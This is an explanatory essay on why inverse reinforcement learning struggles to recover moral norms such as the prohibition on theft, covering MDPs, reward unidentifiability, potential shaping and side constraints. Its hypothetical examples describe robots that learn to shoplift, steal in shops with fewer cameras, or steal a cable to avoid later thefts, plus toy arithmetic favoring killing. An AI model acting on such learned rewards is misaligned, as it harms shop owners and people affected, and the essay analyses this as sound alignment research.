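# Why moral norms are hard to learn as reward functions from observed behavior

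## Inferring values from behavior, and what a norm is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. Some AI researchers have proposed using it to give machines human values, by having the machines observe people, infer what they care about, and act accordingly. Critics reply that moral norms, such as the rule against stealing, mostly can't be learned this way. The dispute is partly about mathematics and partly about what a norm is.

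Suppose a robot works in a shop and, over a month, records several thousand customers taking things from the shelves, paying at the counter and walking out. The owner wants the robot to learn from these records that leaving without paying is wrong, and to follow that rule when she sends it to fetch goods from other shops. The records contain plenty about paying, but it is less clear whether they contain anything about stealing, since perhaps nobody stole anything that month.

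### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

IRL takes its model of behavior from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$ (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). $S$ is a set of states. In the shop, a state might record where the customer stands and whether the item is on the shelf, in the customer's hand unpaid, or paid for and in hand. $A$ is a set of actions, such as pick up, put down, pay and leave. $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ is the reward function, which gives a number $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Some papers write $R(s,a,s')$ so that the reward also depends on the resulting state, but averaging over the possible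 next states turns this back into $R(s,a)$ (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016, *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*).

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and leaving with the item is worth 10 to a customer. If the customer picks the item up at step 0, pays at step 1 and leaves at step 2, the discounted value is $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, before subtracting the price.

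A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its value from a starting state $s_0$ is the discounted reward an agent can expect from following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same sum when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

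In an MDP, $T$ and $R$ depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property), so earlier events matter only if the state records them. If the state leaves out whether someone has paid, a thief and an honest customer at the shop door are in the same state.

Reinforcement learning starts with rewards and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions $(s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\ldots$, and a Markov decision process (MDP) whose reward function is missing. It looks for the reward function that best explains the trajectories. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem in its standard form as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The method therefore assumes that the actions of the demonstrator, the person it observes, are optimal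 or nearly optimal for getting what the demonstrator wants. The classical version also assumes that the learner sees every step correctly and already knows how the world responds to actions.

To keep the search manageable, the learner often treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \cdots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$. The designer chooses the features $\phi$, and the learner estimates the weights $w$ from the data. Abbeel and Ng proposed this in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for tasks such as driving, where an expert balances several aims and would struggle to write down how. In the shop, the features might be owning the item, money spent, and leaving with something unpaid. If the designer omits the last feature, the learner cannot give it a weight, however much behavior it observes.

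The usual reason for inferring what customers want, instead of copying their policy, is that a policy often fails in new settings. A robot that has learned to turn left at the shelves and walk ten steps to the till will get lost in a shop with a different floor plan, while a robot that has learned what the customers wanted can plan a new route. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The best-known early success supports their claim for skills. Researchers recorded an expert flying a helicopter, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features, and used the inferred reward to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced maneuvers, without having to judge whether any maneuver was morally wrong.

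### The case for learning values by observation

The main argument for using IRL to give machines values is that the alternatives look worse. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) consider a utility function, a numerical scoring of outcomes, that covers an entire body of law. They think even a literal translation of the law is far out of reach and would work badly anyway, because legislators write for people who will apply the text case by case and who already share its background values. Much smaller specifications go wrong too. In an example they take from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner that aims to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container will dump the same dirt and clean it up over and over.

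Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue more generally, in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, that a reward-maximizing agent is indifferent to whatever the designer left out of the reward. The designer therefore has to specify both what the agent should do and the much larger, open-ended set of things it should not do.

Russell and colleagues wrote that IRL "may offer a viable approach", alongside other suggestions such as methods modeled on how people acquire ethical values. Russell (2017) went further in a set of conference slides, proposing that a robot's only objective should be to realize human values, that it should start out uncertain what those values are, and that human behavior is the best source of information about them.

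Abel and colleagues reached a similar view by criticizing rule-based robots. One example is a system by Briggs and Scheutz that decides whether to refuse a command by checking logical conditions, such as whether the task would violate a normative principle. Abel and colleagues objected that the robot could not reason about a condition nobody had encoded, and they expected any fixed set of principles to fail in some new situations. They proposed instead a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only indirect signs of the true state. The correct ethical utility function is part of that hidden state, and the agent gathers evidence about it as it would about any other unknown fact. This evidence can come from IRL, human feedback, or spoken instruction.

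They test the idea on Cake or Death, a toy problem from Stuart Armstrong. An agent does not know whether baking cakes or killing people is ethical, and considers each equally likely. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and a wrong guess is worth 0. Baking at once has an expected value of $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, and killing at once has an expected value of $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. Asking a companion first, then acting on the answer, has an expected value of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, so the best policy is to ask.

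Abel and colleagues call this sensible, and it is when the agent can ask. If the agent has nobody to ask, the same arithmetic favors killing by three to one. A person who thought there was an even chance that killing was monstrous would not reason like that. The numbers are artificial, and a designer could add a heavy penalty for killing wrongly, but somebody would have to decide how heavy. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the question to the companion is also a placeholder. They expected IRL and methods of learning from feedback to do in practice what a truthful answer does in the toy problem.

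The contrast between writing moral rules into a system and having it learn them has stayed much the same. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) place IRL at the fully learned end of a scale, next to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's outputs and the rankings guide further training. They note that rules are easy to inspect and regulate, but hard to state precisely (what counts as "harm" differs from one setting to the next) and can contradict each other. Learned systems adapt better and can pick up preferences that people would find hard to put into words, but they need large samples and a trustworthy learning signal. Research on learning values from observed behavior continues, for instance in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*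 (2026).

All of this assumes that the observed behavior is worth learning from. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), which steers an agent toward human behavior without using IRL, explicitly assumes that most human behavior is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing. That is probably a fair assumption for shop customers.

### Norms, preferences and values

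A norm is a standard for what people must, may or must not do, and people who break it can be criticized. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm more exactly as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a certain context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that the others do too.

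Norms differ from mere regularities because people demand that others follow them. Many people put milk in their coffee, but this is only a widespread preference because they don't require it of each other. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm. A camera in the café would record both simply as things that most customers do. People often punish those who breach a norm, but Malle and colleagues leave punishment out of the definition because a community might maintain a norm without ever needing to punish anyone.

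Norms are also narrower than values. A value such as fairness applies to many kinds of acts in many settings, while a norm applies to a particular kind of act in a particular setting. When Malle and colleagues asked people, in preliminary research, what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named were each specific to a single scene. The term "value alignment" tends to obscure this difference. A reward function could capture a person's values fairly well and still omit most of the norms that person follows.

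Norms come in three basic types. An obligation requires an act, a prohibition rules one out, and a permission leaves it open. If $O$, $F$ and $P$ stand for obligatory, forbidden and permitted, and the context $C$ is holding an unpaid item, the shop's rule is $C \rightarrow F(\text{leave})$. The customer is also permitted to put the item back, which is $C \rightarrow P(\text{put down})$. Permissions matter to an observer because people comply whether or not they use them.

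*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) draws the distinction that matters most for reward functions, between norms that work like taboos and norms that work like aspirations. A taboo mainly requires that nobody break it. Kindness toward children is the paper's example of an aspiration, and people can fulfill it to very different degrees, from helping up a child who has fallen in the street to finding homes for hundreds of refugee families after an earthquake. An aspiration suits a reward function quite naturally because more of it is better. A taboo against stealing fits less well, because it is hard to say what "more" would mean for a customer who has not stolen anything.

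How strongly people insist on a norm is a different matter from how well someone meets it. Malle and colleagues point out that demand also comes in degrees, with English using "frowned upon" for mild prohibitions and "forbidden" for strong ones. Reading over a stranger's shoulder is only mildly taboo, but a person either does it or doesn't. A reward function has only one scale for recording both the strength of a norm and how well someone has met it.

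### The critique of 2017

Arnold and colleagues (2017) were responding directly to Russell and colleagues. They agree that machines should learn norms and that coding all of morality by hand is hopeless. Kasenberg (2018) explains in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* that people have too many norms to program in advance, and that norms vary between cultures and over time. But Arnold and colleagues argue that IRL by itself cannot learn these norms.

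Their argument begins with how people judge each other's acts. They use the example of someone turning the valve on a fire hydrant. The person may want to put out a fire or cool down the neighborhood children in a heat wave, and in a drought either act may violate emergency limits on water use. To judge the act, an onlooker needs to know the intention, the reasons, the norms in force and what else the person could have done, and a recording of the act supplies little of this information.

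They also warn that a learner inherits the faults of its examples. In ShopWorld, a small simulated shop they describe, theft can pay, and a robot that applied IRL to agents trained there would learn to shoplift. They concede that bad examples are a problem for all learning by observation, so this cannot count specifically against reward functions. Four other objections, which run through the 2017 paper and the work around it, have more to do with IRL itself:

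- Several values fit the same conduct. A customer who pays may be honest or may be afraid of getting caught, and the trajectory is the same. A learner that saw the right behavior in every state, Arnold and colleagues write, "might know what to do, but not why to do it".
- Prohibitions are not quantities. A reward function puts every consideration on one scale, where a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty, and a taboo on theft is not supposed to give way when the item is valuable enough.
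- Forbidden acts leave no record. Malle and colleagues observe that when people comply with a prohibition there is typically no behavior to see. Arnold and colleagues add that sparing people the need to try everything is exactly what norms are for.
- Norms depend on history. Whether a customer may walk out with an item depends on an earlier event, the payment, and a reward for the current state misses this unless the state happens to record it. For such norms Arnold and colleagues turn to temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

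Their remedy is a hybrid system that stores norms as explicit logical statements, which it can acquire by instruction or observation, and maximizes reward only among the options that best satisfy those norms.

They also want the system to be able to explain what it does, which even a perfect record of behavior would not provide. Someone who asks a robot why it is standing in line might want to hear how it learned what a line is, or that it needs a ticket, or how lines work and why it may not push in. They argue that a system that only tracks preferences does not represent these answers separately, and that people cannot easily find and correct the part that went wrong. Abel and colleagues had already listed a version of this as an open problem in 2016. They suggested that an agent could explain itself by describing the consequences it predicts and how it thinks people value them, but they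 knew of no algorithm that could do so compactly and understandably.

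## The same behavior fits many different values

Arnold and colleagues use ShopWorld to show that a learner copies bad examples, but the same setup also shows how little a learner can infer from a good one. A trinket sits on a shelf, and an agent with 50 dollars can pick it up, put it down, buy it or leave. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent and costs 30. If the agent leaves with the trinket without paying, the shop catches it with probability $p$, and it loses 100. The agent also loses 0.1 for each step in the shop, which is small enough to ignore.

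Buying is worth $60 - 30 = 30$. Stealing is worth $60 - 100p$, because a thief in ShopWorld keeps the trinket's value even when caught. The two options are equal when $p$ is 0.3. If $p$ is 0.2, stealing is worth 40, and an agent with no scruples steals. If $p$ is 0.5, stealing is worth only 10, and the same agent always buys.

Suppose $p$ is 0.5 in the shop where the robot keeps its records. Some of the customers who pay think theft is wrong, some are afraid of the penalty, and a few may simply like paying because they enjoy supporting a local business. The robot records the same trajectory for all of them. (Norm inference is open to a similar mistake, since it can find norms in an agent that has none.)

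### How many rewards fit

The shop is one instance of a general problem, which Ng and Russell had already noticed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked out a condition that a reward function must satisfy to explain a policy, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it compactly. The reward here depends only on the state, so $R$ is a list with one number per state. $P_\pi$ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ is the same table for an agent that always takes action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

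$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the value of each state under $\pi$, so the inequality compares where the demonstrator's usual action leads with where action $a$ would lead. It holds if no other action leads, on average, to better states.

If $R$ is zero in every state, the left side becomes zero and the inequality holds for any policy. A customer who cares about nothing has no reason not to pay, so total indifference fully explains her conduct. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can rule this out. They regard it as a harmless ambiguity, like the choice between counting in dollars and in cents, and a designer can tell the algorithm to ignore constant rewards.

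That still leaves many rewards that are not constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates how much of the reward remains undetermined. It assumes a demonstrator who chooses better actions more often but tries every action occasionally, which makes the records more informative than a perfect optimizer's. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so a complete record of the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. A shop with 5 states and 4 actions has 20 unknowns and 15 equations, so 5 numbers remain free.

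Cao and colleagues show that the free numbers are the values of the states. Pick any value $v(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how random the demonstrator's choices are. If every $v(s)$ is zero, the reward is just $\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$, which restates how often the demonstrator does each thing. If $\lambda = 10$ and a customer holding an unpaid trinket pays 99% of the time and steals 1% of the time, paying has a reward of about $-0.1$ and stealing about $-46$. This reward fits the records exactly without including a fine. It describes a customer who prefers paying for its own sake and never thinks about what happens next. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a shortsighted demonstrator.

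### Differences that behavior cannot reveal

One way of changing a reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, called a potential, and replace $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The added terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, the second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on, until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), along with the fact that any other change, apart from rescaling, can make a different policy best in some environment.

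In the shop, let $\Phi$ be $-20$ while the customer holds an unpaid trinket and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Picking up the trinket now carries an extra penalty of 18. Whatever the customer does next to stop holding it unpaid earns an extra 20, which is worth 18 at the moment of picking up, so the two cancel. A robot with this reward behaves exactly as before. But an inspector reading the reward function would find an extra 20 points for walking out without paying, as well as for paying and for putting the trinket back. She would have to know about the potential to understand that none of these bonuses is a sign of approval. This makes it harder to check a machine's morals by looking at the numbers it has learned.

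In any one environment, many other changes to the reward also leave the behavior the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by assuming the learner has unlimited data and finding which rewards would have produced it.

If the demonstrator always chooses the best action, the learner can discover only which actions are best in the states the demonstrator visits. When the demonstrator pays instead of stealing, the reward for theft could be lower by 1 or by a million. In states the demonstrator never visits, the reward could be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there the better choice.

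A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more about her rewards than one who never does. Skalse and colleagues consider a demonstrator whose probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's advantage divided by a constant $\lambda$. Worse mistakes are then rarer, and their frequency shows how bad they are. If $\lambda$ is 10 and a customer steals once for every thousand times she pays, paying is better by $10 \times \ln 1000$, or about 69. But however much data the learner has, behavior can't reveal potentials, rewards in states that nobody can reach, or how a reward is spread over the possible results of an action, as long as the average stays the same.

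The last of these hides the difference between fear and conscience. Suppose one customer loses 100 if the shop catches her stealing and nothing otherwise, while another feels bad about stealing and loses 50 whether or not anyone sees. When the chance $p$ of being caught is 0.5, both lose 50 on average. Stealing is worth 10 to each and buying is worth 30, so they steal equally rarely. Papers that write the reward as $R(s,a)$ average over the results from the start. This does no harm as long as the environment stays fixed, but it erases the difference between the two customers.

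Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. If the owner keeps the robot in her own shop, it will pay for goods whichever customer's reward it learned. But she wants to send it to other shops. In one where $p$ is 0.1, stealing is worth 50 to the fearful customer and still 10 to the one with a conscience, so a robot that learned the fearful customer's reward will steal.

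Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a reward can depend on the result of an action, then a reward that fits all the old data can have any average value wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one. The theorem describes a worst case, since a sensible algorithm wouldn't pick the strangest reward that fits, and it does not apply to rewards of the simpler form $R(s,a)$. Even so, it weakens the main reason for learning rewards instead of copying policies, which was that rewards transfer to new environments. Economists know a related problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in people's behavior under one policy change when the policy does, and a shop that takes down its cameras has changed its policy in this sense. Cao and colleagues cite the critique as the reason to look for the reward people actually have, and not just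 any reward that fits.

All these results also assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They prove that behavior alone can't separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues its goals. For example, a customer who wants to pay and plans well acts just like one who wants to steal but always picks the action that least serves that goal. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, so the learner needs some assumptions about human rationality or values that it can't get from observation.

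### One norm, two different acts

Arnold and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which different behaviors follow the same norm. Two people see someone in pain. One calls a nurse, and the other rushes over and holds the person's hand. An observer who records only movements would see contradictory responses, but both people are following the norm of attending to someone in pain.

If a learner applies IRL to each person separately, it may conclude that one values phone calls and the other values holding hands. If it pools their records, it may conclude that people care about the two acts equally and choose between them at random. Neither conclusion would help a robot with no phone or hands. And if the learner gives 10 points to each act, the robot will get the most reward by doing both, although either one was enough.

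A defender of IRL can answer that the learner had the wrong features. With a feature such as "someone is attending to the patient", both acts score the same and a single reward function fits both people. The robot could then earn the reward in a third way, such as by fetching a doctor.

This answer is right, but it relies on the designer to supply the feature and so to judge what counts as attending to someone. Arnold and colleagues doubt that a learner could acquire this judgment from examples alone. They argue that learning even to comfort someone with a hurt shoulder would take an unimaginably large number of variations. A method that stores norms as logical statements also needs a term for attending to someone, so the problem isn't specific to reward functions.

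### Observing people in more than one environment

The natural response to the shop example is to watch people in other situations too. Suppose there are three customers. The first fears the penalty of 100. The second ignores the penalty, but her conscience subtracts 50 from her reward for any theft. The third also ignores the penalty, but she enjoys paying, which is worth an extra 50 to her. The price is always 30, and the last column uses a different trinket, worth only 20 to each customer.

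| Customer | $p = 0.5$, worth 60 | $p = 0.1$, worth 60 | $p = 0.1$, worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears the penalty | pays (30, stealing 10) | steals (50, paying 30) | steals (10, paying −10) |
| Has a conscience | pays (30, stealing 10) | pays (30, stealing 10) | leaves without it (0, paying −10) |
| Enjoys paying | pays (80, stealing 60) | pays (80, stealing 60) | pays (40, stealing 20) |

In the first shop, all three do the same thing. Fewer cameras expose the fearful customer, and a trinket that isn't worth its price separates the other two. The objection that payment can't tell a norm from fear or from a taste for paying is therefore too strong if it covers every possible set of observations. It holds for observations from one shop. (The conscience in this example would also give way to a valuable enough trinket, which is a difficulty with penalties in general.)

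Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and a constant. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter first lets the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the candidates each time, to find its best and worst states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ until the agent is indifferent, which shows where the state's reward lies between those of the worst and best states.

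Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that a learner can control the environment this completely. Using such control to learn moral norms would also be unethical if the worst state is somebody's death, because the experimenter would have to give people a real chance of causing it.

Amin and Singh also tested a more limited version, in which the experimenter can only put up walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square is worth 10 to a simulated agent, five are worth 1 and the rest nothing. Without repeated experiments, even the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and settings had an average error of more than 5 on the square it got most wrong. They report that they could identify the rewards effectively by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

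Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough, and they don't have to be designed for the purpose. If two agents have the same reward function but face sufficiently different environments, or discount the future differently enough, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "sufficiently different" in terms of potentials. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward.

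Two shops that differ only in how often they catch thieves fail this test. The potential in the earlier example was 0 whether or not the thief got away, so changing $p$ has no effect on it. The reward with 20 points for walking out unpaid therefore fits the customers in both shops. Comparing the shops can show whether a customer fears the penalty, but not what her whole reward function is. Cao and colleagues also warn that even when two environments differ enough to pass the test in principle, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward if the difference is slight.

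Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly made these limits more precise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for a single environment to continuous states and actions, leaving undetermined only potentials and the rewards for events that the demonstrator's policy never produces. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats the ambiguity as a property of the model that no better estimator could remove, and uses extra assumptions to resolve it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two such assumptions, that a time-varying reward seldom changes and that the reward is a weighted sum of only a few features. Assuming few features is reasonable for a robot with one task but risky when modeling a customer who both fears the penalty and thinks theft is wrong. Either motive alone would explain why she pays,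 so the learner would tend to drop one of them.

The choice of environment matters as much as the number of observations. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), two small grids have the same features but different layouts. A learner taught in one finds a reward that works in both, while a learner taught in the other can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback. Similarly, watching customers in a shop that keeps everything behind the counter would teach a learner little about norms against shoplifting. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies agents who respond to each other, as a thief and a guard do. The exact reward can be impossible to recover from one fixed pair of policies, so the paper aims for a reward that predicts how a player would respond to the other's policy.

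Cao and colleagues assume that both agents have the same reward function, but two shops have different customers, whose reward functions may differ. Suppose that in the shop where $p$ is 0.1, the 40% of customers who are fearful steal and the 60% who have a conscience pay. A learner that assumes one shared reward, with $\lambda = 10$, would infer that paying is better than stealing by only about 4 for every customer, which is true of neither group.

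The learner also has to know what the customers believe. A customer who pays only because she fears being caught will keep paying if she hasn't noticed that the cameras are gone, and the learner will wrongly infer that she pays because she thinks stealing is wrong.

Even a perfectly identified reward function wouldn't show whether it reflects a moral norm. The penalty of 50 that the customer with a conscience attaches to any theft could stand for a moral conviction, shame, fear of God or a strong personal distaste for stealing. Each of these gives the same reward function, and so the same behavior in every possible shop. By Malle and colleagues' definition, a norm also involves demanding that other people comply. One customer might mind stealing only when she does it herself, while another might be outraged to see anyone steal. A learner that records only what they do with the trinket can't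 tell them apart.

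## Prohibitions are not amounts to maximize

The customer with a conscience pays for her trinket even in a shop that seldom catches thieves. But if the same shop sells a ring for 500 and she values it at more than that, she steals it. Her conscience is a penalty of 50, and with $p$ at 0.1 the risk of getting caught adds an expected 10, for a total of 60, which is less than the price of the ring. Most people who object to theft don't have a price above which they would start stealing.

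### Goals and side constraints

The usual name for such a prohibition is a side constraint, a term from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick thought that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. He rejected what he called a utilitarianism of rights, in which the right act is whichever one leads to the fewest violations overall. Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, which is burning down a neighborhood, and the authorities could calm it by punishing a man they know to be innocent. A utilitarianism of rights recommends punishing him, because that violates one person's rights and protects those of many others. Nozick left open whether a constraint gives way when keeping it would lead to catastrophe.

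In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler asked why, if a kind of act is so objectionable, it should be wrong to commit one such act to prevent five others exactly like it. The victim's dignity doesn't explain this, because the other five victims have the same dignity. Scheffler concluded that nobody had yet found a satisfactory rationale for such restrictions. Defenders of these restrictions often reply that people can honor a value without promoting it. Someone who values honesty tells the truth, and she doesn't start lying whenever a lie would increase the total amount of truth-telling. I don't think anyone would call her confused, but Scheffler's question about why she is right remains open.

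An agent that maximizes a reward function tries to bring about whatever the function rewards. A designer who adds "no thefts" to the function has therefore given the agent Nozick's goal of minimizing thefts rather than his constraint against committing them, unless the constraint can be written as a goal.

### Rewriting a prohibition as a goal

Nozick considered a way to turn a prohibition into a goal to maximize. A person could adopt the goal that she herself commit no thefts and give it infinite weight, so that no number of thefts by other people would outweigh one of her own. Nozick dismissed this as a gimmick, but later philosophers took the idea seriously. In *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), James Dreier argued that any moral theory can be stated as an instruction to maximize something, as long as the ranking of outcomes may differ from one agent to another. In *Consequentializing*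 (2009), Douglas Portmore defended the claim that every remotely plausible theory has a counterpart in which people should bring about the best available outcome and every act has the same moral status as in the original.

One can turn a moral theory into a ranking of outcomes by treating each act as part of its own outcome. In each choice, the outcomes that contain acts the theory permits then rank above the others.

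In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown argues that a theory counts as maximizing the good only if it meets three conditions. Its ranking of outcomes must be the same for everyone, some option must always be permissible, and, roughly, its verdicts in different choices must fit together into one ranking. Nozick's constraint fails the first condition because it tells each person to care specially about her own violations. A theory with genuine moral dilemmas, in which a person does wrong whatever she does, fails the second. Reward functions can't represent such dilemmas either. If a robot has promised the last trinket to two customers, either one option has the higher reward and counts as optimal, or the two tie and both do. A negative total reward doesn't mark an option as wrong, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy the same.

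Reinforcement learning has a version of this recipe. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that always does the same thing in the same state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. They call the question of what rewards can express "rather trivial" if this is all it means. For example, a designer who already knows that the robot should pay can reward it for paying.

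A learner that uses IRL, by contrast, doesn't have the verdicts for choices it hasn't seen, and the inferred reward is supposed to supply them. So the rewriting argument can be right about what a reward function can express without helping anyone learn one. Even Nozick's gimmick needs the reward to depend on "I commit a theft" rather than "a theft occurs", and the records don't show which of the two matters to customers. The two lead to different choices only when a customer could stop someone else's theft by stealing something herself, and an ordinary shop could keep records for years without that happening.

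### A penalty works like a price

Suppose the shop catches one thief in twenty, so that $p$ is 0.05. Stealing the trinket is then worth $60 - 5 = 55$, and buying it is worth 30. A customer who pays anyway gives up 25, so her payment shows only that theft has a further inner penalty for her of at least 25.

Suppose the learner settles on 26. (Ng and Russell suggested preferring small rewards, other things being equal, because they are simpler.) Stealing is now worth 29 and buying 30, so a robot with this reward pays. If the price rises to 59, buying is worth only 1 while stealing is still worth 29, so the robot steals. This assumes the robot has more than the 50 dollars of the original ShopWorld agent. With only 50, it couldn't afford the trinket and would still steal it, because 29 is better than going home with nothing.

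The price didn't have to rise that far for the robot to steal. An inner cost of $c$ makes theft a second way to acquire things, at a fixed price of $5 + c$. The robot will steal whenever the shop's price and the item's value are both above $5 + c$. For $c = 26$ that threshold is 31, one dollar above the price the learner saw people pay.

People seem to treat prices and prohibitions differently. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when day-care centers in Haifa began charging parents a small fine for late pickup, more parents came late, and the number stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. A natural reading is that the parents had felt obliged to be on time and then began to see lateness as a service they could buy.

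Norms can give way, but only to certain considerations. Arnold and colleagues say that norms are neither ironclad rules nor utilities, and someone who smashes a shop window to get at a fire extinguisher hasn't abandoned the norm against theft. Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) describes rules as giving people reasons to disregard certain other reasons. On his account, the norm against theft gives a customer a reason to disregard the fact that the trinket is a bargain, but not the fact that there is a fire. A reward function can imitate this by giving lives a very large weight, theft a large one and money a small one. But the money still counts, so a large enough amount will outweigh the penalty for theft.

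*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) tested whether learners treat rules this way. In its simulation, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and people reward one or the other. How often they reward each depends on the situation, and in some situations they never reward the task. The agent has numbers for how much is at stake in the task and in the rule. Brennan and colleagues trained several learners on task stakes up to 3, then raised the task stakes to 6 in the kind of situation where people never reward the task.

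A learner that gave each kind of stake a fixed weight, fitted to experience, broke the rule with probability 0.01 at a stake of 1 and 0.999 at a stake of 6. Small neural networks trained to repeat whatever had earned them a reward always followed the rule up to a stake of 3. At 6 they broke it 69% of the time if they had kept rehearsing past experience, and 83% of the time if they hadn't. Networks trained to predict which action people would reward broke it only 8% to 9% of the time. So perfect compliance at familiar stakes did not guarantee compliance at higher ones, and it made a large difference whether a network had learned to repeat rewarded actions or to predict which actions would be rewarded. These networks are tiny, with two numbers as input, and Brennan and colleagues don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

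### One theft today, two tomorrow

Raising the penalty for theft doesn't help when both options involve theft. Suppose a faulty update tonight will make the robot steal two trinkets tomorrow, and the robot can only stop the update by stealing a cable today. Let the penalty per theft, $c$, be large enough that the value of the goods hardly matters, and let the daily discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9. Stealing the cable incurs a penalty of $c$, while tomorrow's two thefts incur a discounted penalty of $2 \times 0.9c = 1.8c$, so the robot steals the cable. If $c$ is a thousand times larger, the margin in favor of stealing is a thousand times larger too.

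This is Scheffler's puzzle again, with all the thefts committed by one agent. Writing the feature as "I steal" instead of "a theft occurs" stops the robot from stealing to prevent other people's thefts, but not from stealing once today to avoid stealing twice tomorrow. A discount factor below 0.5 would prevent that trade, but would also make the robot shortsighted about everything else. Minimizing thefts before considering any other goal would not prevent the trade, because one theft is still fewer than two.

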